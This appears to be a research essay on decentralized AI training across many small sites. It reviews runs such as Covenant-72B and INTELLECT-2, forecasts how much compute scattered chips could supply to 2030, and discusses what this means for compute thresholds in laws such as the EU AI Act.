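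The sites also need much less memory, because running a model in 16 bits takes about 2 bytes per parameter plus working space, while training it takes about 16. A site with a few dozen chips could therefore generate attempts with a model too large for it to train.

Generation takes up so much of the time because the model produces tokens one after another, and the chips spend most of that time reading the model from memory. Adjusting the parameters takes more operations per token but finishes sooner because the chips can process many tokens at once.

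In asynchronous reinforcement learning, sites don't wait for these downloads. They keep generating attempts with a version of the model that is often two to five updates old while the next one arrives in the background. Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. The project discarded groups of attempts from which the model could learn nothing, such as those that had all received the same score. This shifted even more of the work to generation, which used four times as much compute as training.

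In such a run, about 80% of the compute can come from scattered sites with ordinary connections. The remaining 20% needs one well-connected cluster, or several with some loss from splitting the work between them. The developer also has to pretrain the model first, unless, like Prime Intellect, it starts from a model that someone else has released.

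## How large distributed training runs have become

Companies with several large sites already train frontier models across them, so the size of their distributed runs depends mainly on how many chips they control. Decentralized runs are far smaller. The largest one with enough published detail to calculate its compute, Covenant-72B, took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

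### The record so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares its model with two earlier decentralized models and two trained in ordinary data centers. The compute figures below are 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four answers per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
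|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| K2 | One data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | One data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

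Consilience 40B, from the startup Nous Research, did no better than guessing, although it was trained with almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. The tested version came from the first run of a project that was still under way. INTELLECT-1 did about as well as its size allowed. Epoch AI rates it level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute.

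Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B with 57% of the compute, but this doesn't show that decentralized training is more efficient. Public training data have improved since Llama 2 was released in 2023. The Covenant team also finished training on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, about a quarter of which was instructions. On some other tests the model was slightly worse than K2 and Llama 2, and its chat version solved 64% of a set of school math problems, compared with 79% for K2's. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that such a model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

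Epoch AI lists INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Pluralis Research's 8-billion-parameter model in a range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Pluralis also ran an open project in which more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model. According to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, participants dropped out so often that in some rounds a machine could average its results with only 10% of its peers. Slow machines that kept joining and leaving also held up the fast ones, because the software gave newcomers work first.

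At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run was INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 machines. It started from QwQ-32B, a model another developer had trained, so most of the compute behind the finished model was not decentralized. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally. Pluralis has since tried reinforcement learning on home computers. In its *RL Post-Training on Macs*, the Macs generate attempts while a single data center chip updates the model and publishes a new version about every ten minutes.

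### Inside the largest run

Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run without permission, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. At least 70 participants joined over the course of the run. The system accepted up to 20 contributions per round, and the average was 16.9. At eight chips each, that makes about 135 chips at a time, or a little over 300 H100e.

Participants earned tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for computing work. To detect cheating, a validator program tested whether each contribution reduced the model's errors on the data assigned to that participant. If it reduced errors more on other data, the participant received a negative score, because they had probably copied someone else's work.

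Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of 94.5%, because the chips trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged data for 70 seconds. This is the share of time spent training. The fraction of peak speed was much lower and can be calculated from the paper's other figures. Each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, for 30 steps per round. With 16.9 participants on average, that comes to 200 million tokens, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, every 21 minutes. The network therefore ran at about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly 11% of its chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic or 22% in 16-bit.

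In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the network's effective speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. The run would have taken six days at that speed, compared with 80 days of continuous training at the speed calculated here. The lower speed would make the network more than 4,000 times slower than the same data center.

Renting eight B200 chips cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026, so the run's computing would have cost about $1.6 million. CoreWeave's 28 MW site in Dalton could do the same amount of training in seven hours.

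### Large models, small runs

Several projects have since trained larger models over the internet, but training compute depends on the number of tokens as well as the model's size. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz presents a 100-billion-parameter model as the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet. Macrocosmos, the company behind it, trained the model on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's data, and stopped after about two days because of the cost. The run used about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of Covenant-72B's training compute.

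Macrocosmos used 48 A100 chips in five US data centers and split the model's layers among them. The system trained about 65% as fast as it would have with all the chips in one place, a good result for a method that needs constant communication. But at 9,000 tokens a second, it would need almost four years to process as much data as Covenant-72B was trained on.

Cruz argues that this approach is cheaper to join. A full copy of Orion runs on 16 A100s for about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant participant's eight B200s, and a contributor can join with a single chip for $1.25 an hour. However, the 16 A100s have only about a quarter of the computing power of the eight B200s, so each unit of computing power costs more. Macrocosmos hopes to lower that cost by renting chips at discounts of up to 90%, on the condition that the owners can take them back at short notice.

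Other claims have the same weakness. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on just four connected machines. 0G, a blockchain company, compares its 107-billion-parameter DiLoCoX with Covenant-72B but describes DiLoCoX as a general training framework.

The most ambitious promise came from Teutonic, the project that replaced Covenant's on Bittensor. Its leader, known as Const, announced a model with 1 trillion parameters, according to TAO Daily, a site that covers Bittensor. The project started in April 2026 with 0.9 billion parameters and had reached 24 billion by mid-June. It is more a contest than a shared training run. Contestants submit complete models, and whoever has the lowest prediction error collects the whole reward until someone beats it, so a winner could have trained the model in a single data center. *Teutonic I*, the project's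 model card, acknowledges that nobody has independently reproduced its benchmark results.

### The growth trend and the catch-up sum

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The compute used to train frontier models had been growing fivefold a year, so the gap between them was shrinking by a factor of 4 each year. The time needed to close it is

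years = ln(gap) / ln(decentralized growth / frontier growth)

For a 1,000-fold gap, this gives ln(1,000) / ln(4), or about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the 600,000-fold growth took a full five years, the rate was 14-fold a year, not 20-fold. The gap with the largest frontier runs is also uncertain. It would be about 200-fold if those runs used only 10^26 FLOP, and 10,000-fold if they have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 in mid-2025.

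| Gap | 20× a year against 5× | 14× against 5× | 10× against 5× | 20× against 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.8 years | 5.1 years | 7.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 1,000 | 5.0 years | 6.7 years | 10 years | 3.6 years |
| 10,000 | 6.6 years | 8.9 years | 13 years | 4.9 years |

The splitting loss adds to these times if the aim is an equally good model and not just an equal number of operations. A twofold loss adds half a year at the original rates, and a sixfold loss adds 1.3 years.

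An error in the growth rates matters more than an error in the gap. If the gap is ten times larger than expected, catching up at the original rates takes 1.7 years longer. If decentralized growth is 10-fold instead of 20-fold, catching up takes twice as long, and if it is only fivefold, decentralized training never catches up.

Growth will probably slow, because multiplying the size of the largest run by 20 every year would soon become expensive. A 600,000-fold increase that ends at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP must have started at around 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in half an hour, so the early increases cost very little. If computing power per dollar improves by 37% a year, 20-fold growth means spending almost 15 times as much each year. The cost of the largest run would rise from $1.6 million in March 2026 to about $24 million in 2027, $350 million in 2028 and $5 billion in 2029.

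Growth may already have slowed. Between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, the compute of the largest runs in the table rose eightfold, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but the rest of 2026 also suggests a slowdown. To stay on the 20-fold trend, the largest decentralized run would have had to reach about 10^25 FLOP by December 2026, and no project has published figures for a run close to that size.

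### Folding@home

Epoch AI looked at other projects to see how large a decentralized network could become. The largest volunteer computing project is Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move for drug research. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which over 100 days would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, comparable to GPT-4 and twice the European threshold. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) gives a peak of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would only just reach the threshold over the same period.

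Both figures describe a brief surge in spring 2020, when people joined to support Covid-19 research. Volunteers may be less eager to pay for months of electricity to train a chatbot. Protein simulations also split into pieces that home computers can run separately, while machines training a model have to keep exchanging updates. If training used only 30% of the network's speed, the total would fall to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

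With better hardware, however, a popular project could match Folding@home's peak with far fewer participants, if their connections were good enough. About 5,900 of today's high-end gaming cards could perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization, before any loss from splitting the work between them. Pluralis attracted over 1,700 cards, though many were slower and they were not all online at once.

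### Bitcoin

Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them to run it. Epoch AI values the network's machines and infrastructure at about $30 billion, based on what one mining company pays to add capacity. The same money would buy an AI data center of roughly 1 GW, which could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

This comparison is about money, because Bitcoin machines can do only one kind of calculation, which is useless for training. Someone would have to spend the $30 billion again on AI chips. If those chips were spread over 10,000 sites, a sixfold splitting loss would reduce the 3 × 10^27 FLOP to the equivalent of 5 × 10^26 at one site, about as much as was used to train Grok 4.

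Long, writing for Pluralis, compares electricity use instead and gets a much larger number. Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 GW in 2022, so he argues that a network with the right incentives could assemble far more computing power than any company. But mining equipment for 17 GW costs $30 billion, or about $1.8 million per megawatt, compared with $38 million per megawatt for an AI data center. Miners would therefore need about 20 times as much money to use the same electricity for training AI models.

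The payments also work differently. The Bitcoin network issues new coins to miners, and anyone can check a miner's answer almost instantly. Checking a contribution to a training run takes much more work, as Covenant's validator shows. A training network can also pay participants in new coins, but buyers have to believe the coins will be worth something, which may depend on whether the network produces models people want.

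### Idle chips

A third possible source is idle time on the world's existing AI chips. When Epoch AI made its comparison, the largest data centers each held less than 2% of these chips, so a small fraction sitting idle could in theory match a frontier site. But chips that are idle for a few hours at different times are hard to combine into one long run. Rising rental prices also give owners a reason to rent those hours to other customers.

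### The case for faster growth

Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training at frontier scale is technically feasible but unlikely this decade. It expects slow connections to be a smaller obstacle than obtaining enough chips, and it doubts that leading companies will help, since they can afford more efficient data centers. It estimates from the comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralized runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold and that current growth could continue for three to six years.

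The estimate of three to six years appears to be too long. At 20-fold a year, runs grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years. Three to six years fits fourfold annual growth, the rate at which the gap was closing. On these comparisons, the 20-fold trend would end between 2027 and late 2028, well before decentralized training caught up. The correction strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion.

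Companies in the field are more optimistic. Long argues that decentralized networks can use cheap electricity in places too small for a data center and can earn money from small specialized models while they grow. He thinks they may eventually train the best models simply because they can assemble the most computing power. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) describes decentralized networks as a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. Long thanks Brukhman for comments on his essay, so the two opinions are not independent.

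Many people who make such forecasts also stand to gain from them. Pluralis and Macrocosmos are building the systems they describe, and the price of a network's token can rise with each announcement. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, credits Covenant-72B, Bittensor's largest training run, with a 90% rise in the price of the network's token in March 2026. Covenant AI, the team behind the run, left the network in April, within weeks of the run's announcement. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Covenant AI accused the network of being under one person's control, and the token fell by 15%.

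Optimists about distributed training have been right about the technology. In 2025, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. The participants in Covenant-72B had data center chips and their model was far from the frontier, but it was competent, and they trained it over ordinary internet connections while losing only about 5% of their time to communication.

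Distributed training projects have had limited success attracting computing power. The Covenant team had to extend its training schedule partway through because fewer participants had joined than it needed. A small team with access to ordinary clusters could use more computing power. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open research project with ten full-time staff that began a three-month run in August. The model uses 23 billion parameters for each token and will train on 18 trillion tokens, for a total of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

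Decentralized projects can reach a fixed legal threshold long before they catch up with the frontier. If the compute record for decentralized training grows fivefold a year from Covenant-72B, it will pass 10^25 FLOP in early 2028 and 10^26 in mid-2029. At 20-fold a year, it would pass 10^25 in March 2027 and 10^26 that December.

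## Forecasting the compute that small sites could supply

The largest training run that a developer could carry out at small sites depends on five quantities:

compute for one run = stock × small-site share × obtainable share × FLOP per H100e per run / splitting loss

The stock is the computing power of the world's AI chips, measured in H100e. The small-site share is the fraction of the stock at sites of up to 30 MW, and the obtainable share is the fraction of those small-site chips that one developer could buy, rent or borrow for one run. In 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization, one H100e performs about 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. Dividing the run's total compute by the splitting loss gives the compute that a single site would need to train an equally good model.

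The stock is the best known of these, because Epoch AI can estimate most of it from company disclosures. Normal practice puts bounds on the FLOP per H100e. Experiments have measured the loss from splitting work across about ten sites, but figures for hundreds of sites are extrapolations. The small-site share is known only within wide bounds, and the obtainable share is a guess.

### An illustration for the end of 2025

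Companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Suppose that 30% of them were at small sites, that one developer could get 1% of those, and that the splitting loss was 2.5, Epoch AI's value for about 100 sites:

20,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 × 5.1 × 10^21 / 2.5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This example illustrates the method and is not an estimate. The developer would have 600 H100e at each of 100 sites, or 60,000 in total. The chips would perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations, all of which would count toward a legal threshold. The lower figure indicates how good the model would be.

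Two of the inputs are high. Only 12 to 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and 30% is near the top of the plausible range for small sites. With 16 million H100e and a small-site share of 14%, the result falls to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The next table changes one term of the illustration at a time:

| Term | Range | Compute for one run (FLOP) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
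| Stock | 12 to 20 million H100e | 0.7 to 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.7 |
| Small-site share | 5% to 35% | 0.2 to 1.4 × 10^26 | 7 |
| Obtainable share | 0.1% to 10% | 0.1 to 12 × 10^26 | 100 |
| FLOP per H100e per run | 2.6 × 10^21 to 1.4 × 10^22 | 0.6 to 3.3 × 10^26 | 5 |
| Splitting loss | 6 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 2.6 × 10^26 | 5 |

The obtainable share is by far the largest source of uncertainty. If the five ranges are equally reliable and independent, it accounts for about 70% of the total variance on a logarithmic scale, and the combined range covers a factor of about 250. Better chip counts would hardly narrow that range.

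The terms are not independent. A developer who gets ten times as many chips by using ten times as many sites also has a higher splitting loss, so the result rises only about 6.4 times under Epoch AI's power law.

The distribution of the developer's chips also matters. A developer could get 1% of the chips at 1,000 equal-sized small sites by renting ten whole sites, with a splitting loss of 1.6, or by renting 1% of every site, with a loss of 3.8. Renting whole sites would give more than twice as much effective compute from the same number of chips.

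### Who could obtain how much

In September 2026, small sites held about 4.3 million H100e in the middle case. One percent of that is 43,000 H100e, about a third more than CoreWeave has at its 28 MW site in Dalton. The table applies the formula to four kinds of developer, with a splitting loss of 2 for the first three and 4 for the volunteer network:

| Developer | Obtainable share | H100e | Compute for one 100-day run (FLOP) |
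|---|---|---|---|
| Large company with many sites | 3% to 10% | 130,000 to 430,000 | 3 × 10^26 to 1 × 10^27 |
| Cloud customer | 0.1% to 1% | 4,300 to 43,000 | 1 × 10^25 to 1 × 10^26 |
| State with a large chip industry | 2.5% to 5% | 110,000 to 215,000 | 1 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Volunteer network | 0.007% to 0.1% | 300 to 4,300 | 4 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 |

The range for a large company is based on chip ownership. In the middle case, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own a little under 40% of the chips at small sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share of the world's AI computing power at about 25%, roughly a third of the five companies' combined share. If Google also owns a third of the five companies' small-site chips, it owns about 13% of all chips at small sites.

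It could not use all of them for one run. In a 2024 forecast for the United States, Epoch AI assumed that the company with the most computing power would have 33% of AI data center capacity and could use 80% of that, or 26% of the total, for a single run. The 80% now looks high. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its computing power for research and development went to experiments, not final training runs. If both patterns hold, final runs get less than a quarter of a company's computing power. The 3% and 10% in the table are a quarter and 80% of Google's 13%.

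Even 430,000 H100e is less than half of what Colossus 2 holds, so a company of this size gains little from using small sites. It might still use their otherwise idle chips to speed up a run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports tests in which conventional training was more than 10 to 20 times slower across distant regions than in one place, while the new method ran at about the same speed in both.

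A cloud customer has to find chips that others have not already booked. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a language model trained on rented chips, reports that the main difficulty was finding enough connected machines in one place, rather than the number of chips on the market. Few locations could supply enough at an acceptable price, and those locations kept changing, so the team moved its training between regions several times. The team did not consider capacity scattered over several regions a substitute for one cluster. Methods like DiLoCo would weaken that objection, but many cloud customers have no experience with them.

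Some cloud customers are very large. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100e, or 7% of the 16 million then running, and rented almost all of them. The range of 0.1% to 1% applies to a company with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, not to one with Anthropic's revenue.

States can also order owners to hand over their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The *AI 2027* compute forecast includes some of these and puts the share at about 12%. It also predicts that China will combine its chips into a single national effort. If Chinese chips are as likely as others to be at small sites, the government could obtain 5% of the world's small-site total by taking all the Chinese chips at such sites, or 2.5% by taking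 half. This case in the table uses 16-bit arithmetic because many of the chips are Huawei models without an 8-bit floating-point mode.

Other governments have more limited means. The European Union's 19 AI Factories would have up to 475,000 H100e between them, but using all of it for a single training run would displace every other user.

Volunteer networks have obtained the least compute. Covenant-72B ran on about 300 H100e at a time, or 0.007% of the small-site total. In Import AI (2025), Clark predicted in April that a distributed run would reach 70 to 100 billion parameters by December. Covenant-72B was in progress by then, so the prediction was nearly right, but a model's parameter count is a poor guide to the size of the network that trained it.

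Clark also expected loose federations of organizations that pool their computing power. Such a group could do much better than volunteers with home computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100 chips each. Together they would have 2.3% of the small-site total and could complete a training run equivalent to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. But all 20 owners would have to stop using their data centers for anything else during that time.

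### What keeps the obtainable share low

Price is the most direct limit. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, an essay on the finances of AI labs, reports that Google is paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips. That is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, roughly twice the spot rental price. Large developers pay more because they need many chips together and protection for their models and customers' data.

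Renting 43,000 H100e for 100 days would cost a developer $230 million at the spot price of about $2.25 per H100e-hour, or about $460 million at the price Google pays. Spot prices have risen by more than 40% since February 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024, so rented computing power has not become cheaper in two years, even though chips have improved.

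The essay argues that prices could rise much further. If a program that works as well as a human software engineer could run on one H100, the chip would be worth more than $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times today's spot price. At ten times today's spot price, $230 million would rent only 4,300 H100e. As a reason for doubt, the essay cites a well-known bet in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that several metals would become more expensive in the 1980s, and lost. It predicts a different outcome for chips because manufacturers cannot expand production as easily as mining companies can.

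Prices are rising because people want to use finished models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of users' requests, if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a model with 1 trillion parameters. Demand at current prices was probably between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Capacity is growing 3.4 times a year and demand about 10 times, so even if capacity were three times demand, the surplus would disappear in a year.

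An owner of a small site can therefore earn money from many users without finding one customer for the whole building. A developer who wants the site for 100 days has to pay more than those users would.

Leading labs are also taking up new supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing threefold a year. Both companies are now looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW. If one of them leases a small site for several years, nobody else can use it during that time, but it still counts toward the small-site total.

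Longer training runs have so far eased some of this competition. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Once frontier runs reach their maximum useful length, labs will need even more chips to keep increasing training compute at the same rate.

Coordination is a smaller obstacle than money, but it affects any developer that does not own the sites. To assemble 43,000 H100e at sites with a few thousand each, a developer needs 10 or 20 contracts that start at about the same time, and software that can handle several kinds of chip. If one owner withdraws, training can continue at the other sites, but the developer has to find a replacement or train for longer.

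### Low, middle and high scenarios to 2030

The scenarios use the three supply paths to 2030. In the middle path, annual sales of computing power grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year after 2026. Two other forecasts support that rate. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* splits the recent threefold annual growth into factors of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from shifting production capacity from other devices to AI. It forecasts that the last factor will run out around the end of 2027, and the other two multiply to 1.7. *AI 2027* projected that after 2027 chip production would grow by a factor of 1.25 a year and efficiency by 1.35, which also gives 1.7. Memory may be a tighter limit. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that demand for high-bandwidth memory should exceed supply for at least three years.

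| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold by the end of 2030 | 320 million H100e | 670 million H100e | 2.1 billion H100e |
| Share at sites up to 30 MW, 2026 to 2030 | 5%, falling to 2.5% | 14%, falling to 10% | 35% throughout |
| Obtainable share | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

There are no measurements for the two lower size cut-offs, so the scenarios assume that a tenth of the computing power at small sites is at sites with at most 1,000 H100e, and a hundredth at sites with at most 16 H100e. A run needs more sites when they are smaller, so the splitting loss is 2 for sites up to 30 MW, 3 for sites up to 1,000 H100e and 4 for sites up to 16 H100e. By Epoch AI's power law, these losses correspond to about 30, 300 and 1,200 sites.

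| Sites up to | Scenario | One run, end of 2026 (FLOP) | One run, end of 2030 (FLOP) | Passes 10^25 | Passes 10^26 | Passes 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | Low | 7 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 2027 | After 2030 | After 2030 |
| 30 MW | Middle | 1.9 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 | Before 2026 | 2026 | 2029 |
| 30 MW | High | 2.4 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^28 | Before 2026 | Before 2026 | 2026 |
| 1,000 H100e | Low | 5 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 | After 2030 | After 2030 | After 2030 |
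| 1,000 H100e | Middle | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2026 | 2030 | After 2030 |
| 1,000 H100e | High | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 | Before 2026 | 2026 | 2028 |
| 16 H100e | Low | 3 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^23 | After 2030 | After 2030 | After 2030 |
| 16 H100e | Middle | 1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | After 2030 | After 2030 | After 2030 |
| 16 H100e | High | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 2026 | 2029 | After 2030 |

These dates show when a developer could carry out such a run, not when someone will. They assume chips are usable as soon as companies sell them, so allowing for installation would delay each date by three to six months. But a legal count includes the operations lost to splitting the run across sites, so it would reach each threshold sooner. In the middle scenario for sites up to 16 H100e, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2028.

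One full 30 MW site can pass 10^26 FLOP by itself, but sites with fewer than 1,000 H100e would have to be linked to do so. A single site with 1,000 H100e would need almost 200 days to reach even 10^25 FLOP.

The results for the smallest sites are probably too high for later years. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips already has about 20 H100e, and by 2030 two new chips may exceed 16 H100e. Fewer and fewer owners will have less than 16 H100e, unless they keep old chips or use gaming cards, which Epoch AI's sales figures leave out.

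The high scenario is also less likely than its assumptions suggest when considered separately. Chip supply can grow that fast only if AI companies spend trillions of dollars a year on chips, and they would then use most of them themselves. An outside developer seems unlikely to get 5% of the supply for use at small sites.

A slump in spending might give a developer access to more computing power than a boom would. Suppose spending stops growing, as in the low path, owners are left with chips they cannot rent out, and one developer gets 5% of the chips at small sites. If small sites hold 10% of the stock in 2030, the developer could carry out a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the middle scenario's figure.

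A developer would also need a growing budget to keep obtaining the same share of the chips at small sites. In the middle scenario, 1% of those chips is 74,000 H100e at the end of 2026 and 670,000 at the end of 2030. A 100-day run on the 2026 amount would cost $400 million at today's spot price. The same run on the 2030 amount would cost $1.3 billion, even if rental prices fall in line with the 30% annual improvement in chips. A developer with a fixed budget of $230 million could afford about 120,000 H100e in 2030, enough for 3 × 10^26 FLOP after the splitting loss.

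### Rising supply and a falling share

Small sites' share of computing power can shrink even as the amount they have grows quickly. *AI 2027*, for example, forecasts that owners outside China, other than the largest American companies, will go from holding 27% of the world's AI computing power to 14% by the end of 2027. But it also forecasts that the world total will grow tenfold from early 2025, so these owners would still have about five times as much as before.

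The same happens in the middle scenario for sites up to 30 MW. The table compares a run on 1% of their chips with the largest run anywhere:

| End of year | Small-site share | H100e at small sites | Run on 1% of them (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) | Largest run divided by small-site run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14% | 2.8 million | 7 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 | 12 |
| 2026 | 14% | 7.4 million | 1.9 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 14 |
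| 2027 | 13% | 14 million | 3.7 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^27 | 21 |
| 2028 | 12% | 25 million | 6 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^28 | 36 |
| 2029 | 11% | 42 million | 1.1 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^28 | 65 |
| 2030 | 10% | 67 million | 1.7 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^29 | 120 |

The compute available to a developer using small sites grows about 24-fold in five years, making a fixed threshold easier to pass. But the developer falls further behind the frontier, because the ratio of its compute to that of the largest run falls from a twelfth to less than a hundredth.

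The column for the largest run starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 and assumes threefold growth a year, which gives about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, the size Epoch AI judged feasible in its 2024 forecast. *Slowdown After 2028* finds faster growth between 2022 and 2026, when the computing power of frontier training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year. If the largest runs kept growing at that rate, the gap in 2030 would be about 300-fold.

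Epoch AI reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That growth cannot last until 2030 on the middle supply path, because the largest run would then need about 680 million H100e for 100 days, slightly more than all the AI chips sold by that date. Frontier growth therefore has to slow, and small sites will then fall behind less quickly.

The most capable models may also need less compute than this trend suggests. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In the middle scenario, 1% of the chips at small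 sites would be enough to train a model that needs less than 10^26 FLOP.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that unmonitored computing power could become dangerous soon, if it is not already. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's statement covers most models, not all, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Copying these models at small sites would also require Anthropic's methods. The formula covers only the final training run, not the many experiments needed to develop such methods. A developer with 43,000 H100e for 100 days could train one model of this size but would have little compute left for those experiments. If the methods became public, however, the gap in compute would protect the leading labs much less than the table suggests.

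### What would prove the forecast wrong by 2028

The middle scenario makes several predictions that people could check at the end of 2028:

| Quantity | Middle scenario | The forecast is wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold in total | 210 million H100e | The total is below 150 million or above 340 million |
| Share at sites up to 30 MW | 12% | A full count finds less than 4% or more than 35% |
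| Largest run by a developer without large sites | Up to 6 × 10^26 FLOP | Someone trains the equivalent of more than 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Largest run anywhere | 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP | It is below 8 × 10^27 FLOP |

In the third test, a run above 3 × 10^27 FLOP would show that a developer had obtained about 5% of the chips at small sites, but the absence of such a run might only mean that nobody had wanted one. The fourth test compares small sites with the largest run. If that run is below 8 × 10^27 FLOP, the gap between them will be no wider than in 2025. The size of the largest run will be hard to check, since labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

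Rental prices will give an earlier signal. In 2028, renting 1% of the chips at small sites for 100 days will cost about $800 million if prices fall in line with improvements in chips, or $1.4 billion at today's spot price. At $10 per H100e-hour, it would cost $6 billion, which only the largest companies and states could afford. If the price fell below $1, many more developers could afford 1%, and the high scenario's 5% would be more plausible.

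The splitting loss needs a test at a larger scale. The forecast would be too optimistic if a well-run project using at least 10^25 FLOP across about 100 sites needed more than five times as much compute as a single site. A loss below 1.5 would make scattered chips almost as useful as chips in one place, and the obtainable share would matter even more.

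## What this means for thresholds on training runs

A developer who spreads a training run over many small sites has the same legal duties as one who trains in a single data center. The main laws base these duties on the total compute used to train a model, and their definitions do not mention where the chips are. Small sites can still weaken these laws, because more developers can reach a threshold and a regulator may never learn that a large run took place.

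### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider, usually the developer, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025 to companies anywhere in the world that offer such models in the EU. A provider can try to convince the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

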